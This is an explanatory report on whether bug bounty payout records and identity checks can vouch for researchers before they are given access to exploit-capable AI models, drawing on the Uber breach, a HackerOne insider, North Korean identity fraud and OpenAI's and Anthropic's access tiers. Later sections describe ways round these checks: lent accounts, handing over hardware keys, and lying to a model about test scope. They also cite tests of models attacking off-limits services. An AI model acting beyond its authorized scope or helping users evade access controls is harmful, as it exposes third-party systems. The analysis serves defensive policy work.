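HackerOne should still have had a name on file. In December 2017, after the payment became public, Mickos said that HackerOne always received identifying information on a W-9 or W-8BEN tax form before it paid an award, Firstpost reported. He repeated this at the Senate hearing but declined to discuss many aspects of the Uber incident, citing legal proceedings. If HackerOne followed its rule here, it had at least one tax form before the bitcoin was paid.

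It is unclear what was on any such form or whether it was true. The intruders may have invented a name, used someone else's, or given HackerOne a true name that Uber never saw. Whatever was on file doesn't seem to have helped Uber, whose staff spent weeks on a search that a truthful form could have ended in minutes.

A false tax form would probably have gone unnoticed at the time. The IRS wouldn't normally have checked a W-9 from Glover against its records until 2017, after Uber had identified him, and it wouldn't normally have seen a W-8BEN from Mereacre, who was in Canada. Under the terms HackerOne (2017) published two months after the payment, hunters could use a pseudonym but had to provide "accurate, complete and up-to-date" details to receive a bounty. Giving false details would therefore breach the contract, but the requirement alone wouldn't reveal that they were false.

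### How Uber found them

Mat Henley, who led the search for the intruders, described it at Sullivan's trial in 2022. It went as follows:

1. Uber had the intruders sign the nondisclosure agreement through Adobe's electronic signature service, hoping to capture an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The intruders hid their location with a VPN, but one address didn't seem to change like the others.
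2. That address belonged to Cloud South, a hosting company in West Palm Beach, Florida. Two days after Uber asked, Cloud South named the customer who was renting the server, a man in India.
3. The man turned out to run a small hosting business of his own. The traffic came from one of his customers, who went by "Liquid Sigma".
4. In February 2015, Liquid Sigma had offered a reward on a hacker forum for cracking a password. The person who earned it displayed his Bitcoin address in his forum signature, so Henley could find the payment on the public blockchain and, from it, Liquid Sigma's wallet.
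5. Henley looked up that wallet in a publicly available dump of Bitcoin addresses and the email addresses registered with them. The email address led to Glover.

By December 16, Henley had Glover's name and street address. On January 2, 2017, he sent Glover a friendly email that began "Hey Brandon" to let him know he was no longer anonymous.

Step 4 relied on the record of a 22-month-old payment that Liquid Sigma had made, not received. The payment had nothing to do with Uber or HackerOne, and the record did not come from a payout check. Henley could use it only because a stranger had advertised his wallet and someone had published a list connecting wallets to email addresses. An intruder who used a new wallet for every payment would have left no such trail.

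The promise of a bounty did help, because it gave the intruders a reason to keep talking and to sign a document. John Flynn, Uber's chief information security officer, told the Senate that using the bug bounty program had assisted the search, but he hadn't worked on that part of the investigation. In *Response to Written Questions Submitted by Honorable Jerry Moran to John Flynn*, he described the payment process as part of identifying the men but was not sure whether Uber paid before it knew who they were. The FBI affidavit alleges that Uber paid first and identified the men in January 2017. Henley's date for finding Glover is earlier, perhaps because the affidavit refers to the point at which Uber had identified both men. On either account, the payment didn't depend on knowing who would receive it.

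### What Uber did with the names

After tracing the two men, whom it had paid $100,000, Uber sent staff to interview them and had them sign the agreement again under their real names. The agreement stated, falsely, that they had taken no data, and it promised that Uber would not seek "civil or criminal remedies" as long as they complied with its terms. Uber did not report them to the police, and for most of a year the interview and second signature were the only consequences of being traced.

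That changed after Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who disclosed the breach in November 2017 and fired Sullivan. Federal prosecutors charged Mereacre, who pleaded guilty in 2019. A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*.

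Sullivan appealed, lost, and then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court. The *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) contains the appeal court's ruling, as amended in November 2025. Sullivan had argued, among other things, that the agreement authorized the intruders' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeal court held that authorization depends on whether the intruders had permission at the moment of access. It also warned that if companies could grant permission afterwards, intruders could steal data, demand a ransom, and then insist on new bounty terms that made the theft legal.

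Under the ruling, work that earned a bounty may still have been a crime, so a payout record used as a reference shows only that a company decided to pay. If an AI developer had checked Uber's payouts in early 2017, before the breach became public, Lena Novak might have appeared there with an honest $3,000 bounty for a password-reset flaw. The two intruders, with $100,000, would have looked like the best researchers in the program.

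### The employee who resubmitted other people's reports

In the 2022 case, the dishonest person was a HackerOne employee who triaged reports for several customers and had access to the platform's systems from April 4 to June 23, according to The Hacker News (2022). The employee read hunters' reports, then contacted the affected companies outside the platform and presented the same flaws as new discoveries, hoping to be paid.

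The Stack reports that the employee approached seven customers. On June 22, one of them asked HackerOne to look into a message from someone using the handle "rzlr". The message described a flaw that matched one the customer already knew about. Hunters often find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted this was a coincidence. HackerOne says it identified the employee and cut off their access in less than 24 hours. It fired the employee on June 30 and published its account the next day.

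The employee also opened a sock puppet account on HackerOne and received bounties through it for "a handful of disclosures". Under the rule Mickos described in 2017, that account should have had a tax form on file. HackerOne therefore paid its own employee, possibly several times, and its payout check did not reveal who was behind the account.

Three kinds of records helped HackerOne to build its case:

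- Payment providers gave HackerOne more information about the suspicious bounties when it asked. Security Affairs quotes HackerOne's incident report, which says the money led to an account that "financially benefited" the employee.
- Network traffic supplied additional evidence that the same person was using the sock puppet and the main account.
- Access logs covered every report the employee had opened. HackerOne reviewed them for the whole period of employment to work out which programs were affected, according to Vumetric's *Rogue HackerOne employee steals bug reports to sell on the side* (2022).

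The phrase "financially benefited" does not necessarily mean that the account was in the employee's name. The employee may have used a relative's or friend's account, in which case a tax form in that person's name would have looked normal. HackerOne would have needed the payment provider's help to find out where the money ended up.

News reports disagree about whether payment records first pointed to the HackerOne employee. According to Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022), HackerOne cut off the suspect's access and locked the laptop before confirming the link to the sock puppet account by tracing the payments. TechRadar's *HackerOne employee stole bug reports and collected the bounties* gives the opposite order. Malwarebytes' version seems more likely, because HackerOne acted within a day and payment companies don't usually answer questions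 about their customers that fast.

HackerOne could have found a suspect that quickly from its access logs. If, for example, 30 employees had each opened at least one of the copied reports but only one had opened all of them, a single database search could have identified that person. But the logs alone couldn't have proved that the employee had done anything wrong, since opening reports was part of the job. The payment records showed that the employee had profited.

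### How much the payment data helped

| | Uber, 2016 | HackerOne, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | The intruders' own email | A customer's doubts about a duplicate report |
| Time from that sign to a name | 32 days for Glover | Less than 24 hours |
| Evidence from the payout itself | None known; the promise of payment led the intruders to sign a document | Link between the sock puppet's bounty and the employee |
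| Other evidence | IP address, hosting records, an old Bitcoin payment, a published list of wallets | Network traffic, access logs |
| Outside help | A hosting company and one of its customers | Payment providers and the customer who complained |
| Did the payout check stop the payment? | No | No |

HackerOne's payment data was useful because the company already had a small group of suspects and could compare an account at a payment provider with the details of a person on its own staff. It also owned the logs and the laptop, and it was a customer of the payment providers. Uber was looking for two strangers who could have been anywhere in the world, and because it paid them in bitcoin, there was no bank it could ask for their names.

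An AI developer trying to trace a bounty hunter who had misused its model would be in a position closer to Uber's than to HackerOne's. It could search its own records of the account's activity, but the bounty platform would hold the hunter's tax form and bank details, and the bank would hold its own file on the hunter. Neither company would have to answer an informal request, and privacy law might forbid them to answer. Tracing the hunter through a court order or police investigation could take weeks or months.

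The records are better now than in 2016. HackerOne has added an identity check to the tax form, so someone in Glover's position would have to show a document or find someone else to do so. However, intruders with stolen data have bargaining power that an ordinary hunter lacks. Uber gave in when its intruders refused to sign their real names, and an equally frightened company could skip the identity check by sending bitcoin directly instead of paying through a platform.

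Tracing someone quickly also depends on somebody noticing the problem. HackerOne identified the employee less than a day after a customer complained, but by then the employee had already had access to reports for 11 weeks. If the customer had accepted the duplicate report as a coincidence, nobody would have looked at the payment records.

### Does traceability deter people?

Being able to find offenders might also deter people from offending. Mickos argued this to the Senate, writing that HackerOne records data about every hunter and rewards only those who follow the rules, so "criminals go elsewhere".

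The Uber intruders broke in without going through the bug bounty program and, according to Flynn, didn't know about such programs at first. Uber brought them to HackerOne. According to an interviewer's report read at the trial, they feared legal action and built an elaborate scheme to hide their identities and location. The fear made them more careful, but they still demanded and took the money.

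HackerOne's employee presumably knew better than most people that the platform kept logs and payment records, and did it anyway. The employee may have expected nobody to question a duplicate report. The quality of the records hardly matters to someone who thinks nobody will have a reason to open them.

These two cases became public because the people involved were not deterred, so they don't show that deterrence fails in general. Someone who considered copying a report but decided against it because their passport scan was on file would not appear in the public record, so that record would contain only failures even if the deterrent were very effective.

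Paying offenders may also cancel out the deterrent. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounties, asked at the same hearing why a hacker would follow the rules for $10,000 if stealing 57 million records earned $100,000. Anyone who learned of the Uber payment in November 2017 could have concluded that intruders get paid even when a company finds out who they are. The later prosecution showed that they can also be punished, but there was no guilty plea for another two years.

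Mickos' reasoning about ordinary bug bounty programs doesn't carry over to AI access, because an exploit-capable model is valuable to a criminal. In written answers to the Senate, he said that a criminal gains nothing by joining an ordinary program, because it gives participants no special access. When a program does provide something valuable, such as test accounts with deeper access to a system, he wrote that hunters go through additional screening, which can include a criminal background check.

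To find out whether traceability deters misconduct, researchers would need to compare programs with and without traceability. HackerOne's identity rule of August 2026 offers a chance to do this because it covers bug bounty programs but not vulnerability disclosure programs. At companies that run both, researchers could count extortion demands, copied reports and unauthorized downloads in each program before and after the change. If misconduct fell in the bounty programs but not in the disclosure programs, that would be evidence of deterrence.

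The count of misconduct would have to include messages sent directly to companies, such as those HackerOne's employee sent to seven customers. Otherwise, a move from the platform to email would look like a fall in misconduct. Researchers would also have to allow for better detection, since a platform that knows its hunters' identities may record more misconduct even as the true amount falls.

Serious misconduct is probably too rare to measure precisely how much identification reduces it. If 1 in 10,000 anonymous hunters commits a serious offense each year and identification halves that rate, researchers comparing 100,000 anonymous hunters with 100,000 identified ones would expect 10 offenses in the first group and 5 in the second over a year. But 15 offenses divided between the groups purely by chance would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. Common violations, such as opening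 a second account or submitting invented flaws, would give a clearer result, but the people who commit them may not respond to the same risks as someone planning an extortion.

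## People who passed identity checks and still did harm

A person can do harm through a verified account using either a borrowed identity or their own. The real owner of a borrowed identity may be a victim of theft or may have lent it willingly. The best-documented borrowed identities are those used by North Korean IT workers on American payrolls. A much-discussed case of harm under a person's own identity is EncryptHub, a malware author whom Microsoft apparently credited with reporting flaws in Windows, although there is no sign that anyone checked his identity.

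### Christina Chapman and the stolen identities

Sanctions bar US companies from employing North Koreans, so North Korean programmers take remote jobs under other people's names. Much of their pay goes to the North Korean government. Christina Chapman, an American living near Phoenix, helped them from October 2020 to October 2023. She kept their work laptops in her house so that employers believed the workers were in the United States, and she passed on their wages.

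The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that Chapman helped IT workers get jobs at 309 US companies in a scheme that used 68 stolen identities, an average of more than four companies per identity. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison in July 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme* reports that the workers earned more than $17.1 million, and gives a slightly higher count of stolen identities, at more than 70. Chapman charged the workers $176,850, about 1% of their earnings.

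Investigators took a long time to establish the scale of the fraud. They searched Chapman's house in October 2023. When prosecutors announced charges in May 2024, they counted at least $6.8 million in earnings and more than 35 people with false tax liabilities, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024). Both figures had at least doubled by the time she pleaded guilty in February 2025.

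### How a payroll record can be complete and still name the wrong person

A job in the United States creates more official records than a bounty does. A new employee signs Form I-9 to state that they may work in the country and shows the employer supporting documents. Some employers send the details to the Department of Homeland Security, which compares them with government records. Each year the employer reports the employee's wages to the Social Security Administration, which shares the report with the IRS.

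In Chapman's case, Homeland Security received false information on more than 100 occasions, and much of the workers' income was recorded in tax and Social Security records under the victims' names. HR Dive reported that the indictment also alleged false eligibility forms and false information about wages and benefits.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang*, a court filing in a similar case, traces one such record. Wang, of New Jersey, pleaded guilty in September 2025. In December 2022, someone overseas applied to a California software company as "Thomas H.", a real US citizen, and the company hired the applicant the next month.

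| In the company's file | What it seemed to show | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's license and Social Security card | Thomas H. had proved who he was | Both were forgeries with the real Thomas H.'s details |
| Signed Form I-9 | Thomas H. had sworn that he was a US citizen living in California | Someone overseas had signed it |
| Wages of about $198,850 | Thomas H. had earned a salary | The money went to an account registered to someone in Taiwan |
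| More than 15 months of pay | Thomas H. was a working software engineer | Thomas H. had never worked there |

The name, Social Security number and citizenship claim matched because they all described the same real person. Comparing them with government records would not have exposed the impostor, and a criminal background check would have searched the victim's record. More paperwork wouldn't necessarily have helped, because an extra document makes an identity more certain only if an impostor would struggle to provide it. Someone who has stolen one person's details can often use them on several forms.

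Only the account that received the wages didn't match the other details. HackerOne requires the bank account to be in the hunter's own name, which would forbid such an arrangement, but the rule only helps if someone compares the names.

The real owner of an identity is often best placed to notice the fraud. If the real Thomas H. earned $60,000 at his own job and the IRS had reports of another $150,000 in his name, his tax return would look false, and he would have to show that he had never worked for the software company. Prosecutors told the court that one of Chapman's victims was denied unemployment benefits because an IT worker was using the victim's Social Security number (Gerut, 2025, *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*).

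A victim of the same fraud on a bug bounty platform would be less likely to find out, because the IRS normally gets no report of small bounties or of payments to hunters abroad. If a thief used Lena Novak's details, she might not learn of it until she tried to open an account and found one already verified in her name.

### A false work history as a reference

Wang's group used another stolen identity, "Lan Duc N.", at two companies. A semiconductor distributor in Massachusetts paid about $117,600 in wages under that name between January and November 2023. In January 2024, a California defense contractor hired "Lan Duc N." as a software engineer. If the contractor had asked the distributor for a reference, the distributor could have replied, in good faith, that Lan Duc N. had worked there for most of a year.

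Ten days after the contractor hired him, the worker began downloading files from its servers, including export-controlled technical data. The contractor had paid him only about $33,760 in wages before payments stopped in April, and its main loss came from the access it gave him. An AI developer that relied on a bug bounty hunter's payout history could make the same mistake, because the person now using the account may not be the one who earned the payouts.

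Wang and an accomplice, Zhenxing Wang, received sentences of 108 and 92 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) reports that the whole scheme involved more than 100 companies, at least 80 stolen identities and over $5 million.

### People who lent their own names

Some workers used identities that their owners had agreed to lend, rather than stolen ones. Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026) reports that the applications passed employers' vetting, which included video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The bank accounts were in the three men's names too.

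US companies paid about $1.28 million in salaries through this arrangement. Travis, an active-duty soldier at the time, received at least $51,397. Salazar got at least $4,500 and Phagnasay at least $3,450, so some people will lend their names for little money.

Fraud with a lent identity is harder to discover than identity theft. Someone who lent his identity and receives a tax form for a job he never did already knows why, and has a reason to keep quiet. Sanctions screening doesn't help either, because the company checks the lender's name against the lists while the money goes to someone it is not allowed to pay.

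The practice continues. In September 2026, federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). The FBI warned in October that North Koreans were paying Americans for a growing range of services, including verifying identities and appearing on camera. Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security firm DTEX, had described similar arrangements to Fortune (2026) in April. A July 2026 advisory from the State Department, the FBI and 10 allied nations was meant for online platforms as well as employers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

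### Freelance accounts with one owner and another user

Freelance marketplaces resemble bug bounty platforms more closely than employers do, because people sign up from anywhere, prove their identity online and collect payment for separate pieces of work. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas IT workers could buy or rent identities to use on these marketplaces. He managed as many as 871 identities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, and his clients got work at 40 US companies. A judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison in February 2026. He and Chapman shared at least one customer, who had a laptop sent to Chapman's house.

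Didenko's case mainly involved stolen identities. Heiner, a member of the Security Alliance's intelligence team, found evidence that other people had verified their own accounts and then handed them over. It came from chats, instructions and copies of identity documents in online storage that Heiner links to North Korean workers. In most of the arrangements Heiner saw, the worker kept 80% of the earnings and the account owner got 20%. Some owners seem to have understood what they were agreeing to, but others may not have.

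According to a chat from September 2024, the recruiter had used a Ukrainian woman's account on the marketplace Upwork so heavily that Upwork blocked it. Her identity was real, so Upwork was reacting to how someone was using the account.

Heiner's material shows that such arrangements exist but not how common they are. Its examples come from job and freelance sites, so they don't establish that North Koreans use verified bug bounty accounts. But the same arrangement would work on a bounty platform. Lena could pass HackerOne's check with her own passport, file her own tax form and give her own bank details, then let someone else do the hacking. She would keep $1,000 of a $5,000 bounty and pass on $4,000. HackerOne would have correct information about Lena but none about the hacker.

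Yearly renewal would do little to stop such a partner, because Lena would have a reason to take another selfie as long as she received her 20%.

### EncryptHub and the reports to Microsoft

In March 2025, Microsoft fixed two Windows flaws and credited the reports to "SkorikARI with SkorikARI". One flaw involved the label Windows uses to warn about downloaded files, and the other was in File Explorer. Outpost24, a Swedish security company, had been investigating someone known as EncryptHub for running malware campaigns. Its report *Unmasking EncryptHub* identifies SkorikARI as another of EncryptHub's usernames.

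Outpost24 believes that he tried bug bounty programs with little success and turned to crime in the first half of 2024, before he reported two flaws to Microsoft. It thinks he very likely used both flaws in his own attacks. On the day Microsoft credited him, he began offering exploits for sale on a Russian-language forum, and he later advertised exploits for those two flaws.

The evidence that EncryptHub and SkorikARI are the same person is fairly strong. EncryptHub tested malware on his own computer, and it collected his passwords and accounts, some of which Outpost24 obtained. He also used personal email addresses for criminal work. Outpost24 saw ChatGPT conversations in which he discussed both his reports to Microsoft and his break-ins, and had the chatbot translate an email from Microsoft's security team about a report. But Outpost24 has kept most of what it learned about him private,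 so outsiders can't check all the evidence.

His identity is less certain. Outpost24 describes a man who left his hometown in Ukraine about ten years earlier, but warns that its account of his life is not verified. Trend Micro's *A Deep Dive into Water Gamayun’s Arsenal and Infrastructure*, which covers the same activity under another name, calls the attacker a "suspected Russian threat actor". The Hacker News' *Microsoft Credits EncryptHub* (2025) says he probably worked alone, while Outpost24 does not rule out collaborators. Outpost24 mentions no criminal charges over the malware, so this attribution rests on security firms' research, whereas Chapman and Wang admitted their crimes in court.

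There is also little evidence that Microsoft paid EncryptHub. He told ChatGPT that he had "two confirmed reports with rewards" from Microsoft, but Outpost24 doesn't describe a payment record, tax form or identity check. If Microsoft paid him, it would probably have needed his tax and bank details. A public credit shows only that Microsoft accepted a report from someone using that name.

EncryptHub is therefore not a proven example of a verified hunter who did harm. HackerOne knew who its dishonest employee was, so that case is a better example of harm by someone whose identity was known. But EncryptHub's case shows that one person can do useful security research and commit crimes at the same time.

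EncryptHub would have passed a perfect identity check if he had shown Microsoft his own passport. A criminal records search might have found more, because Outpost24 saw evidence suggesting he had spent time in jail around 2022, though that is part of his unverified life story.

An identity check might also have delayed Microsoft's fixes, because EncryptHub could have refused it and sold the flaws without reporting them. A company can use an accurate report even if a criminal sends it, but giving that criminal a tool for writing exploits is riskier because he can use the tool on other people's systems.

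His conversations with ChatGPT contained better evidence of his intent than a passport would. Outpost24 found that he had used the chatbot for almost all his code, including malware. In February 2025, he asked it whether he was better suited to legal or criminal hacking, and ended by writing that he would "go into the dark side". A developer that reviewed those conversations would have had reason to restrict his account even without knowing his name.

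### What better document checks would change

Better document checks would reduce the use of stolen identities, but they would do nothing about a person who shows their own document.

| Check | Stolen identity | Lent identity | Genuine identity with harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document validation | Can catch a forgery | Passes a genuine document | Passes a genuine document |
| Face matching and liveness | Can catch someone using another person's genuine document | Passes if the owner takes part | Passes |
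| Sanctions screening | Screens the victim | Screens the lender | Screens the right person, who is probably not listed |
| Criminal background check | Searches the victim's record | Searches the lender's record | May find earlier convictions |
| Repeat identity check | Gives another chance to catch the impostor | Fails if the owner still cooperates | Passes |

Better validation could have caught the forged license in the name of Thomas H., for example by comparing it with the issuing state's records.

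The benefit of detecting forged documents depends on how many dishonest applicants use them. In an invented example of 100 such applicants, 40 use forged documents, 40 use lent identities and 20 use their own. Nobody knows the real shares. A check that catches 90% of forgeries would stop 36 applicants and one that catches every forgery would stop 40, but the other 60 would pass either check.

Better checks could also change the shares. If forgeries stop working, paying someone for a real identity becomes more attractive. That would still be some improvement, because the lender is a real person whom investigators can find and question, as they did with Travis. But the lender may know the other person only by an online name, and the harm may already be done by the time investigators find the lender.

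### Why these cases don't give a rate

Neither the payroll cases nor the EncryptHub case shows how likely a verified person is to do harm. Prosecutors counted 309 companies in Chapman's case because they were victims, without counting the honest remote workers those companies had also hired. EncryptHub is one person, and nobody has established that he was verified.

No one publishes a count of verified hunters who later commit crimes, and a platform would struggle to produce one. It knows whom it has banned, but it may never learn that "tidepool" also sells stolen data under another name. Outpost24 connected EncryptHub's two names because he made careless mistakes, and a more careful person could have remained a respected researcher in public. Borrowed identities would also distort the count, because a crime by someone using Lena's account could count against Lena, while the real offender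 would not appear among verified hunters.

HackerOne and Bugcrowd could publish how many verified accounts they ban each year, separating bans for poor reports from bans for shared accounts, extortion or unauthorized access. Those figures would miss crimes committed elsewhere, but they would give AI developers a minimum rate of known misconduct among people who had passed the identity check.

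## OpenAI's and Anthropic's identity checks for cyber access

OpenAI and Anthropic both check the identity of individual security researchers before they relax the limits on what their models will do. Researchers who pass can get only the lowest access tier. Each tier sets which security requests a model will carry out. At both companies, only organizations can apply for the tier that covers exploit development, and they must provide much more than proof of identity.

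### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI calls its program Daybreak Access, or Trusted Access for Cyber. Since August 2026 it has had two tiers above ordinary use, which OpenAI describes as follows:

| | Ordinary use | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organizations | Organizations |
| Intended work | Code review, patching | Triage of flaws, malware analysis, incident response | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
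| General models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |

Penetration testing means trying to break into a system at its owner's request. Red teaming is a broader exercise in which testers imitate a real attacker to test an organization's defenses.

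Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else on OpenAI's strongest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue users of the original Astra.

OpenAI seems to have restricted individuals' access since August, when it announced the two tiers and described both as available to approved individuals and organizations. According to its current help page, individuals cannot apply for Red. A few individuals have Red access as exceptions, but there is no way to request one.

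### How much each tier unlocks

OpenAI's August test, in which GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of the advanced security requests, also covered Blue and an older cyber model:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary use | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of 1,000 such requests, a bug bounty hunter would get about five more answers with Blue than with an ordinary account, and about 935 more with Red and the newer model.

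Blue has little effect in this test because it removes only one of OpenAI's two limits on security requests. Separate software screens requests and can block them, and the model itself is trained to refuse some. Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's own refusals still stopped nearly everything. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a Mac program that gets past the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. The program could help a tester show a client what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, or help a thief take it. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, and the other three combinations refused.

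The 2.0% is a poor measure of Blue's value for everyday defensive work, because most of the requests OpenAI chose fall under Red. GPT-5.6 Sol may still write exploits for Blue users. In a separate test, models had to turn a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the usual limit of 300 turns. A Blue user therefore has a model with much of the ability needed to write exploits, and whether it helps depends heavily on what she asks and how.

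OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November 2026. The launch figures in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) measure how often the model attacks something it shouldn't, and don't include a completion rate. The test gives the model a hard task in an environment that also contains off-limits services that are easy to break into. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked off-limits services in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in no runs.

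That is a large improvement, but it addresses the model's mistakes, not users' lies. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model stays "within the scope that researchers set". If a hunter falsely tells the model that she has permission to test a bank, it will treat the bank as in scope.

### Lena applies to OpenAI

Suppose Lena Novak, the hunter known as "tidepool", works alone in Ljubljana and that OpenAI offers Daybreak there. She can apply for Blue, and she has to secure her account before OpenAI will look at her passport:

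1. She signs in to OpenAI's Daybreak page with an account on an eligible paid plan.
2. She turns on Advanced Account Security and registers at least two secure ways to sign in, one of which must be a physical security key.
3. She saves a set of recovery keys. OpenAI then signs her out of every device, and from now on she can't sign in with a password or a texted code.
4. She signs back in and goes through the identity check, which the verification company Persona runs.
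5. She chooses which hardware key she will use for Daybreak.
6. She checks her status page for the result.

Completing all six steps doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers risk, the work Lena plans to do, and her ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It may ask for other "trust information", which could include a bug bounty record, but it doesn't list one among its examples or say how much it would count. jakubfras, a practitioner whom OpenAI admitted, also warns in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained* that passing the identity check doesn't guarantee access to the specialized models.

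If OpenAI approves her, Lena still has to switch Daybreak on when she uses Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because it is off by default. A bug bounty program's policy should count as the explicit permission OpenAI requires, at least for the systems it lists. She can't share or sell her access.

### What the hardware key adds

A hardware security key is a small device that signs a login request with a secret stored inside it. The secret can't be copied off the device, so a thief who tricks Lena into typing her password on a fake site still can't log in.

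OpenAI accepts only security keys whose model has a current certificate for FIDO2, the technical standard for this kind of login. During registration, the key sends signed information about its make, which OpenAI checks. A passkey (a login secret that replaces a password) stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify, and neither do two key models made by TrustKey.

OpenAI told individual users to have a key by September 1, 2026, then moved the deadline to October 1. New applicants need one from the start.

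The key also gives some protection after the document check. Whoever signs in to Lena's account next March must have a device that she registered, or her recovery keys. This works well against thieves but poorly against a partner she has chosen. Lena could give him the key, or register a second one and mail it to him. She could also leave a key plugged into a laptop at home that he controls from abroad, an arrangement like the one Christina Chapman ran for North Korean workers.

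In return, hunters risk losing access. If Lena turns off Advanced Account Security or removes her only qualifying key, she can lose her approval and have to repeat the identity check and reapply. If she loses the device, she can use another registered key or start a recovery that includes a 48-hour wait. If she loses all her sign-in methods and recovery keys, she may lose the account for good, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the security settings.

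### Rejections, and approvals that OpenAI took back

Support staff can't overturn a failed identity check either. Lena may get another attempt, but if she is still ineligible, OpenAI won't tell her which check she failed. Every service in GSA's study rejected some honest people, so some honest hunters will probably fail OpenAI's check too and have no one to ask for a review.

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it can't approve hunters who live where Daybreak is unavailable, whatever their record. Applicants whose documents show that they are under 18 also fail.

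It is hard to say how many hunters have applied and failed, since neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help pages give a count. OpenAI doesn't explain its rejections, so a hunter who complains publicly about one usually can't tell readers whether the cause was a blurred photo, her location or something in her history.

OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process and withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts, which it had already approved. In a notice posted by August 2026, it apologized and invited the account holders to verify again under the current rules, but it did not promise to restore their access.

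OpenAI hasn't explained on its help page what the fault was or how many accounts it affected. Since it responded by removing access, the fault probably let some people pass without a complete check. They may all have been honest, but for some period OpenAI's records listed people as verified when it could not vouch for their checks, and anyone relying on those records could not have known.

### Anthropic's three tiers

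Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 6, 2026, when the company replaced it with three tiers. Anthropic sets them out in detail:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of flaws | Penetration testing, red teaming, offensive tools, exploit development | Offensive testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
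| What applicants must show | Identity or business registration, and a description of their security work | The same, plus evidence of a real security program or testing business | Authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only her | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

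Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference at every tier. It also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious purpose.

Organizations must attest to security controls that become stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, they need multi-factor login and must replace API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, they also need phishing-resistant login, accounts on the company's domain, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login and managed devices with malware protection.

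A careless company could make a false attestation, but Anthropic can enforce some of the rules itself. On its developer platform, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If a company exceeds its limit of approved users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

The revision helped individuals in one respect, by adding the Mythos models to every tier. Anthropic had at first reserved these models for selected organizations, but now a lone hunter with Defense Access can use one of its strongest models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. OpenAI doesn't offer Blue users equivalent access to Astra.

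### Lena applies to Anthropic

Lena needs a paid Claude plan but doesn't need a hardware key for now. In Anthropic's verification portal, she chooses to apply as an individual, which limits her to Defense Access.

Persona runs this identity check as well. She shows it an original physical document, such as her passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona rejects scans, photocopies and digital IDs. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check typically takes less than five minutes, and Persona keeps the images on its own systems. Anthropic can view the records there when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

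If the check fails, Lena gets several attempts and can then ask Anthropic to have a person review her case. This is the clearest difference between the two companies' identity checks, since a blurred photo could lead to a final rejection at OpenAI.

She then describes her security work, adds links to any evidence, and accepts the program's terms. She must normally let Anthropic retain data from her use so it can watch for misuse. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. If it approves her application, her access turns on automatically, and if it rejects it, she can reapply after a week.

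From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Anthropic addresses its current security requirements to organizations, so it isn't clear what someone with a personal plan will have to do under the new rule.

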